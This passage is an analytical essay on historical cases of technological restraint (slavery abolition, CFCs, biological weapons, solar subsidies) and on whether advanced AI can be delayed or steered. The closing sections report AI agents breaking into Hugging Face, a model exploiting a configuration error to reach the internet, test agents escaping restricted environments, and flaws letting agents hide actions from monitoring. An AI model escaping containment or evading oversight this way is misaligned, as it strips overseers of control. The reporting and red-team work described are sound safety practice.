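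The other reply is that several movements arose separately, which would suggest deeper causes. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. But these cases were not all independent. Quakers were active on both sides of the Atlantic, and Danish officials expected Britain and France to act soon. A visit to London inspired a founder of the French abolitionist society. In West Africa, Islamic movements tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders but did not oppose all slavery.

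Haiti is the strongest case of abolition with a separate origin. The rebels of Saint-Domingue won their freedom fourteen years before Britain left the slave trade, which counts against Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* similarly criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral change and neglecting revolution, war and the buying off of slaveholders. Enslaved people always had a reason to fight slavery, with or without a British abolition movement. But revolts had failed for thousands of years before Haiti, so they probably could not have ended slavery everywhere without support from powerful governments.

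The evidence therefore supports MacAskill's claim that slavery could have lasted much longer. It gives less support to the claim that slavery could have lasted indefinitely. Even another fifty years of the Atlantic trade, at the average rate of 1811–1850, would have meant about 2.6 million more captives.

### Forced labour after abolition

Employers and governments soon found other ways to make people work. British planters replaced many freed workers with indentured labourers from India, whose contracts they enforced with fines and prison. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, and Southern states leased convicts to plantations and mines. In the twentieth century Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each forced millions of people to work.

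Slavery is now illegal everywhere, but it continues underground. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, about one person in 290. Governments imposed 3.9 million of those cases, including forced work in prisons.

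## Ozone chemicals, biological weapons and solar power: how governments changed which technology won

Britain used its navy to end most of the Atlantic slave trade, but this worked only against weaker countries. Governments have since changed which technologies people use by milder means. They used trade rules and payments to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, promised each other not to make biological weapons, and bought solar panels until the panels were cheap. How well this worked depended on what users gained from the old technology, what they could use instead, who could cheat and whether anyone would notice the cheating.

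### The chemicals that every country gave up

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928, when many refrigerators ran on gases that were toxic or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so manufacturers soon used them in spray cans and foam as well.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the stability of these gases made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

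The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, because other propellants were cheap and easy to find. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, since nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

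DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it had little to lose, and it hoped to sell patented substitutes at several times the price. A ban would create a market for them that DuPont could not create by itself. But self-interest alone doesn't explain the timing very well. DuPont made its 1988 promise less than two weeks after a large scientific panel had blamed CFCs for the loss of ozone, a finding that also made stricter laws much more likely.

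In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

Members also had to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this changed the incentive to join. Suppose a country gains 3 units a year by staying out and using cheap CFCs, but would lose 10 if all its trade in the restricted goods stopped. If members make up 20% of the market, the country loses 2 units by staying out, so it is still better off outside. If they make up 40%, it loses 4 and is better off joining. Above the threshold of 30%, membership spreads as a popular keyboard or network protocol does, because each new member gives other countries more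 reason to join. The drafters made it unlikely that the treaty would start below the threshold by requiring ratification by countries with two thirds of world consumption before it took effect.

China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion. Nearly every country joined, so members rarely had to use the trade restrictions, and it is hard to tell how much the threat of them mattered compared with the money.

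World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty bans. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that it would lose about two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

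### Catching the cheats

Some manufacturers still had a reason to cheat after 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The slowdown implied about 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

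In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and global emissions had already fallen sharply by that year.

The cheats were therefore small factories, hiding from their own government as well as from other countries. Researchers caught them because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so instruments can measure it far from its source. But the discovery took about six years, and nobody could locate the rest of the emissions because many regions had no monitoring station nearby. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. The warning is about measuring ozone, not tracing illegal emissions.

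The treaty also has a legal gap for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators exempted them because they expected production to decline and only about 0.5% to escape. An April 2026 study in Nature Communications, which Down To Earth summarises, found that their use as raw material rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes.

CFCs last for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Nature Communications study estimates that the exempted chemicals could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. That implies recovery around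 2066 without the delay, not 2040, so the study must be measuring recovery differently. A newer assessment may revise all these dates. Its executive summary is already out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any single year is poor evidence either way. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) notes that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual winds around the South Pole. It would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting material as in 2000.

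### A weapons ban without inspectors

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the army then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

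Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were worth having. Germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so the United States had good reason to discourage interest in them.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran many of the laboratories and factories, which also did real work on vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and prepared weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

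In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

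This violation was far larger than the CFC-11 violation and stayed secret for much longer. A laboratory can make dangerous germs without releasing anything that a foreign instrument could detect. The equipment isn't proof of a weapons program either, because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists biological weapons among the valuable technologies that people have held back from, but adds that perhaps they just aren't useful. If so, the ban on them is weak evidence that states can give up weapons they would find useful.

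The American record fits that view, since the United States gave up biological weapons but kept its nuclear weapons, and kept chemical weapons for decades more. However, American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from the air could infect people over thousands of square kilometres. And the Soviet Union, which had good military advice and plenty of nuclear weapons, still thought biological weapons were worth heavy spending for two decades.

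The Soviet programme also shows that a norm cannot stop a state that wants the weapons and expects to get away with making them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites it as the best example of governments doing in secret what most people consider unethical. The secrecy is not clear evidence for the norm, because the Soviet Union had other reasons to hide the programme. For example, the United States might have restarted its own programme if it had known about the Soviet one.

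Better evidence that the norm has an effect comes from countries that could make biological weapons but had no nuclear weapons to rely on instead. Most of them joined the convention, and few are known to have run a programme afterwards. Iraq did, in secret. The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, probably mainly because they had low military value. But the norm helps explain why so few other countries have followed the Soviet Union, and why no government today openly claims a right to the weapons.

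### Buying solar panels until they were cheap

Governments promoted solar power with subsidies and guaranteed prices rather than a ban. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for years it was too expensive for almost anything except satellites. In 1994 Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels, at first paying about half the cost. Germany went much further in 2000 with a law that made grid companies buy solar electricity at a fixed price for twenty years. Owners of new installations received about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour, several times the cost of electricity from a coal plant, and German consumers paid the difference through their bills.

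German demand drew in Chinese manufacturers, who also received cheap land and loans from local governments. In 2011, when European countries began to cut their support, China introduced its own national fixed price for solar power. Two years later it was the world's largest solar market.

These purchases mattered because solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of a product falls each time the total amount ever made doubles. If x is the total made so far, then

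cost at x = (cost at x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−b), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b)

For a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32. If panels cost 100 units per gigawatt once the first gigawatt exists, the cost falls like this:

| Doublings | Total made (gigawatts) | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 51 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

The first 20% fall takes only one extra gigawatt, but after ten doublings the next 20% fall takes another 1,024 gigawatts. Governments therefore get far more learning from each gigawatt if they buy early.

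The curve also gives the cost of making a technology competitive. Suppose the first gigawatt has been built, the next will cost about $4 billion, and customers will pay only $2 billion per gigawatt without a subsidy. A government that covers the difference has to keep paying until the total reaches 8.6 gigawatts, which costs it about $4.3 billion. If a rival at half the price means customers will pay only $1 billion per gigawatt, the government has to continue until 74 gigawatts, which costs about $30 billion, or seven times as much.

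Solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Total installed capacity doubled about 21 times in between, so the cost fell by roughly 24% per doubling. A line fitted through all the years gives about 20%.

It is less certain that buying panels caused the whole fall. Output and cost could move together because cheap panels sell better, or because technology improves with time anyway. François Lafond and his colleagues tried to separate these effects with data on American military production in the Second World War, when the army bought what it needed almost regardless of price. They attributed about half of the fall in production costs there to experience and half to the passage of time. For solar panels, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall between 1980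 and 2012. If these estimates are roughly right, solar power would have become cheaper without the subsidies, but considerably later.

In 2024, electricity from a new large solar plant cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, about 90% less than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts of panels that year. The research group Ember found that in the first half of 2025, solar supplied nearly 9% of the world's electricity and all renewables supplied 34%, overtaking coal for the first time.

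In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago uses renewable energy as his main example of people steering technology. He puts it at close to half of electricity production, which is too high. Renewables make up almost half of the world's generating capacity, but they produce a smaller share of its electricity, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night. His example is still a good one, because subsidies made solar panels cheap and the panels stayed cheap. A temporary head start would have faded once the money stopped, as it did with wartime synthetic rubber.

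This method also avoids the problem of cheating. A CFC ban fails if enough countries or factories ignore it, so almost everyone has to take part. But a few large buyers can make a technology cheaper for everyone, because production costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. Each country has a reason to let others go first, since it can buy the cheap panels without having paid to develop them, but one or two willing governments may be enough. German consumers took on well over €100 billion in payments for solar power, and much of the benefit went to people in other countries.

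But making a rival cheaper doesn't remove the old technology. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024 because demand for electricity was growing. Solar power's share of electricity can rise every year while coal use also rises, and the effect on the climate depends on how much coal people burn, not on coal's share.

The learning curve can also work against a technology. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition slowed nuclear plant construction from about 1970, so builders stopped learning how to make the plants more cheaply. The plants then stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build them.

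### How often do people turn down a useful technology?

CFCs and biological weapons are famous cases, so they may be misleading. A few researchers have tried to compile longer lists, mostly to find out whether people could slow down AI.

Grace lists about ten areas, including human cloning, genetically modified food and fracking, where she guesses that worries about safety or ethics make research or use far slower than it could be. She counts slow progress as well as outright refusal, and says she had no time to review many other things that could be on the list.

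AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. DuPont's retreat from CFCs is doubtful by this standard, because the company expected to profit from the substitutes. Nixon's decision is also doubtful if his main worry was that other countries would use germs against Americans.

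The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, and then picks promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives its estimates for the three it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
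| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards that take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

AI Impacts lists CFCs and biological weapons as plausible cases but has not investigated them. It also points out that the large numbers are less impressive than they look, because they measure what the world could have gained, while a temptation depends on what the person deciding could have kept. A drug company, for example, would not have collected trillions of dollars for ending a pandemic a month earlier. The group considers this the main reason to doubt its own cases.

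The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has the longest list of cases of technological restraint. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. His survey also includes delays and technologies that people abandoned after building them. He counts about 160 candidates and says that many need much more analysis.

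Some of these cases look weak. The Tokugawa limits on firearms were far looser than in the popular story. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but electric cars also had a shorter range because of their batteries. Other cases, such as the many nuclear weapons programmes that governments dropped, are much stronger.

None of these lists can show how common restraint is, because their compilers looked for examples of it. A fair estimate would start with every technology that seemed valuable at some date and count those that people then turned down. That would be difficult, because projects cancelled at the planning stage leave few records. Maas, writing as criticalmaas, makes a related argument for including evidence from premodern societies, whose achievements are easy to overlook when they built in wood or wrote nothing down.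 But including cases more readily makes it even more important to check each one.

### When a delay is as good as a refusal

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, accepts that people can delay a powerful technology but says that "forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond our capabilities". Its main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. It thinks nuclear power was easy to restrict only because coal and gas could do the same job.

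Mechanize is right that substitutes matter. Governments acted against CFCs in spray cans first because alternatives were already available, and the treaty became much stricter as chemists developed others. Drago replies that the rest of the claim is unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say that a technology nobody has built isn't decisive enough or will be built later. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Mechanize is recruiting engineers to automate jobs and Drago co-founded a company, Workshop Labs.

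The claim would be testable if it came with a date. Restraint on geoengineering did weaken with time. Researchers largely avoided the subject until a climate journal took it up in 2006, and AI Impacts reports that the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years. But two decades later, nobody has deployed geoengineering on a large scale.

Grace thinks people too easily dismiss any delay that can't last forever as worthless. A delay can also become permanent if something better arrives in the meantime. A government that put off building coal plants in 2000 might still have built them in 2005, but by 2024 it could have bought cheaper solar power and needed fewer of them.

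Delays can also do great harm. One of Grace's examples is strep A, a common bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. The vaccines might not have worked, but the ban kept researchers from running the trials to find out.

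## Advanced AI: whether its arrival can be delayed, directed or stopped

Mechanize's claim that people can delay a powerful technology but never forgo it is one step in a longer argument about AI. The company's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

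1. Each invention depends on earlier ones. Once those exist, somebody soon makes the next one, and often several people make it independently.
2. Civilisations that had no contact with each other developed much the same technologies, so a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. People can delay or regulate a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, but they can't do without it for good.
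4. AI that replaces workers will have an advantage of this kind over AI that only helps them.

They conclude that AI will eventually do almost every job, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for somebody else to do so. They also think people should welcome this, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Mechanize gains if talented people believe the argument, which is a good reason to check it but not to reject it.

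Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something that will happen anyway. Mechanize can reply that automation would bring medical cures, so having it sooner would save lives. But if a few years matter that much, people who fear AI have just as good a reason to try to delay it.

"Inevitable" can mean that advanced AI will exist someday, that it will arrive at roughly a certain time, or that it will take a certain form and be controlled by certain people or organizations. These claims need different evidence. Someone who wants advanced AI never to exist has to show that people can refuse it permanently, while someone who wants ten more years of safety research only has to show that its arrival can be delayed.

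### A conjecture without a date

The "technological completion conjecture" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes in *The Future of Humanity* holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns only whether a capability arrives, and research priorities can affect the timing. Bostrom argues that even a neglected capability will arrive eventually, because progress elsewhere will open an indirect route or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

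A permanent ban on advanced AI is much harder to enforce than a delay because training an AI with a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. To use an invented rate, suppose the cost halves every year. A project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years and $1,000 in twenty. A ban that now has to stop a few giant companies would by then have to stop hobbyists. Governments could slow the fall in cost by also limiting progress in chips.

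Bostrom points out that his conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult for anyone ever to reach, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continued. A lasting refusal to build advanced AI would be an example of the second case. The conjecture therefore can't be used as evidence that such a refusal is impossible, because accepting the conjecture already means assuming that none will happen.

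He also allows that, if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all, and notes that people may never use a capability they have. Barnett and colleagues go much further, saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now.

A full nuclear war could have ended most research for generations, breaking Bostrom's condition that development continues. Avoiding such a war has sometimes depended on one person. In 1962 a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges around his submarine. In 1983 the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm when a warning system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles.

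These cases show that a single decision can matter enormously, but not that small events usually change the course of history. If one inventor dies young, another often makes the same invention a little later, so many such accidents have little lasting effect. A small event has lasting effects when it destroys the whole process, or when two rivals are almost evenly matched and each gains an advantage as it becomes more common. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to explaining history by the will of a few powerful people rather than by impersonal forces. It accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what limits human agency.

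### Inventions made twice

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once were what needed explaining.

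The telephone is a weaker example than the others because Gray's supporters have long alleged that Bell saw Gray's patent filing. Hall and Héroult drew on the same published chemistry and on electric generators that had only recently become practical, which fits the claim that inventions appear once their prerequisites exist. But a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out those that nobody made for centuries after they became possible.

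Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference. Suppose ten teams are working on the same invention and each has a 10% chance of success in any year.

| | Chance that somebody succeeds within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams | 65% | 96% |
| Nine teams, after one gives up | 61% | 94% |
| Ten teams, after a restriction cuts each team's yearly chance to 1% | 10% | 26% |

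An engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize is like one team that gives up while its rivals keep working. A restriction on everyone could still cause a long delay. Examples like Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same aluminium smelting process in 1886, are not evidence against this, because nobody was trying to stop them.

Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's chip revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave 80,000 Hours a similar account of why AI breakthroughs tend to fall within a certain window. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were fast enough to make them useful. If nobody had thought of them by then, computing would have kept getting cheaper until any doctoral student could experiment and probably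 find them.

Drago replies that people's choices sped AI up. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars promised by wealthy donors, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, and notes that experts' forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But the shrinking forecasts show only that progress was faster than experts expected, not what caused it.

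The two-year gap before GPT-4 suggests that it could hardly have come much earlier, but doesn't show how much later it might have come if fewer people had wanted to pay for it. Dafoe's argument about cheap computing implies a limit on the delay, but that limit depends on how fast chips improve, and companies improve them faster when AI developers are buying. The evidence from invention therefore supports a range of years rather than a fixed date, and governments could widen that range by controlling chips.

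### Toys with wheels and no carts

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless shared, including irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials, hereditary nobles and professional armies.

Some of their evidence is weak. Their examples include the concept of zero, but Spain got it from India by way of the Arab world. They also say that civilisations developed the wheel independently. Drago answers that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had wide, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

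The usual explanation for the missing carts is that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull them. Drago finds this inadequate, because people could have pushed handcarts, and because the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry packs. But llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the people with the wheeled toys. The absence of carts is good evidence that people can overlook a useful application for a very long time, but weaker evidence that they considered it and rejected it.

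His other examples are technologies that people lost. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for astronomical calculations in the second century BCE, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century CE. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

Even when civilisations converged, they often did so at very different times. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BCE, more than two thousand years before the earliest known writing in Mesoamerica. Convergence of this kind would be compatible with advanced AI arriving in 2030 or in 4030. Modern communication would surely make the gap much smaller, since researchers can now read about each other's work within hours, but the Aztec example can't help to show this.

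A determinist can answer that societies without carts or states don't count, because they weren't truly technological civilisations. Maas, writing as criticalmaas, considers five ways to draw this line and rejects them all. For example, if people define a civilisation by its stone monuments, roads and standing army, it is circular to observe that all civilisations developed them. Counting only societies that held out against their rivals leaves out those that did well for centuries before they lost.

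Maas takes most seriously the idea that only the societies that led towards the Industrial Revolution matter. But historians disagree about what made that revolution possible. If the main cause was cheap coal, only choices about mining were important, whereas if it was a culture of improvement, most earlier choices of technology hardly mattered. He would therefore admit evidence from all societies and then weigh each case separately.

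He is right about the circularity, but most of these societies could differ partly because no rival was forcing them to change, and such isolation is now very rare. Their history is better evidence that other paths can work than that companies or governments under competitive pressure will take them.

### Smugglers, silk and warheads

Besides nuclear weapons, Barnett and colleagues give three examples of governments that failed to control a useful technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within about five years as the software spread across the internet.

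In all three cases, some governments tried to control something that people elsewhere wanted and could easily copy from a book, a drawing or a file. These cases are poor evidence about whether an agreement among all the main producers would work. Even a single country can keep a technology to itself for a long time if copying is hard. A reply to a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit gives the example of silk. For several centuries after the Silk Road opened, China kept people further west from learning how to raise silkworms, although anyone who had learned would have grown rich.

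Nuclear weapons are good evidence that somebody will build a decisive weapon once it is possible, but much weaker evidence about who will end up with it and what they will do with it. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, nine countries have nuclear weapons. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but they play it down because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been possible for only about one generation. These are fair reasons not to expect people to refuse AI permanently, since AI could give an advantage much sooner. But as another of the replies to Kulveit points out, a delay of one generation might be very useful if people spent the time learning how to build AI safely.

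Kulveit's own objection is that the argument treats people's inability to act together as permanent. Humanity is not very coordinated now, he writes, but it has been getting better at acting deliberately, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose among technologies. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

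Kulveit offers no measure of this trend. The ozone treaty fits it, but the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme does not. One sceptical reply gives the people building coordination almost no chance of winning the race. Still, to refute Mechanize's claim that steering can't work, Kulveit only has to show that it could.

Another reply uses the analogy of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. Even if the car is certain to stop, its passengers have good reason to care whether it brakes gently or hits a wall.

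### AI that helps and AI that replaces

Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate their case for full automation. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so people's time limits how many rooms can be cleaned. A factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. If robots become good and cheap enough, it is hard to see how a cleaning company that insisted on using people could compete.

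Drago accepts that this competition is real but thinks people can direct money and talent towards AI that helps workers. He expects this AI to get cheaper as more people buy it, as solar power did. Workers who fear for their jobs would be eager customers, and they far outnumber companies. He thinks the work has to start now, because people who have already lost their incomes can't buy much.

Researchers also have some bargaining power. Drago cites a report that Meta raised an offer to one of them from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. His comparison with solar power has a serious weakness. Making solar panels cheaper doesn't improve coal plants, but a model that can help a lawyer draft a contract may need only a little more reliability to draft it alone, so money spent on helpful AI can also speed up the replacement of workers. His description of AI agents as "stumbling" was reasonable in 2025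 but is out of date. In 2026, agents that OpenAI used to test its own defences found previously unknown software flaws.

Dafoe has broader doubts about changing the order in which technologies arrive. Someone has to find two workable paths, see that others are neglecting the better one, and predict the consequences of each. The market might also have produced the preferred technology anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop the method, but companies needed it to make their products usable. Dafoe guesses that without those researchers it might have arrived about two years later.

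He still favours investing heavily in safety, and would look for problems that companies won't have a commercial reason to solve in time, such as an AI that hides its real aims. This is much narrower steering than Drago proposes, but it doesn't require anyone to refuse a profitable product.

Someone can accept that full automation is coming and still doubt that it will turn out well, because how a change happens can matter a great deal even when the end result is similar. Britain would probably have lost most of its empire eventually, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

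Barnett himself has estimated a one in three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below the level needed to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100, according to Drago. People could still live well on investments, welfare payments or charity, as Barnett expects. But they would depend on governments that no longer needed their labour. Drago notes that governments funded by oil often neglect their citizens, though Mechanize can point to Qatar as an exception.

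Another question is whether people would stay in charge. In the discussion under Kulveit's post, Barnett writes that he objects to AI taking power by force, but much less to AIs gradually gaining power through legal rights and voluntary trade. The essay doesn't mention this, although many readers who would welcome cheaper medicine would presumably object to it.

### A year of short pauses

The essay appeared in October 2025, so the following year is an early test. On Mechanize's account, companies and governments may slow down briefly, but none will give up a large advantage while its rivals carry on. If Kulveit is right that coordination is improving, rivals should start to make agreements that become more binding over time. If Drago is right, companies should change the kind of AI they build, but this would take longer to show.

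Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote that policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mechanize would expect a single company's promise to fail in this way.

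OpenAI has paused training more than once. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

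During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its restrictions on internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

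The eleven-day pause made OpenAI's systems more secure but can hardly have changed when advanced AI will arrive. Outsiders also have limited ability to check such fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other vulnerabilities in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

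OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving it was real restraint, but customers would have had good reason to avoid such a model anyway. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't undo the research that went into it.

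Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published in September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Evaluators may make AI safer, but they don't by themselves slow its development. Both leaders said publicly that they wanted a slower race, but neither had agreed to slow down with the other.

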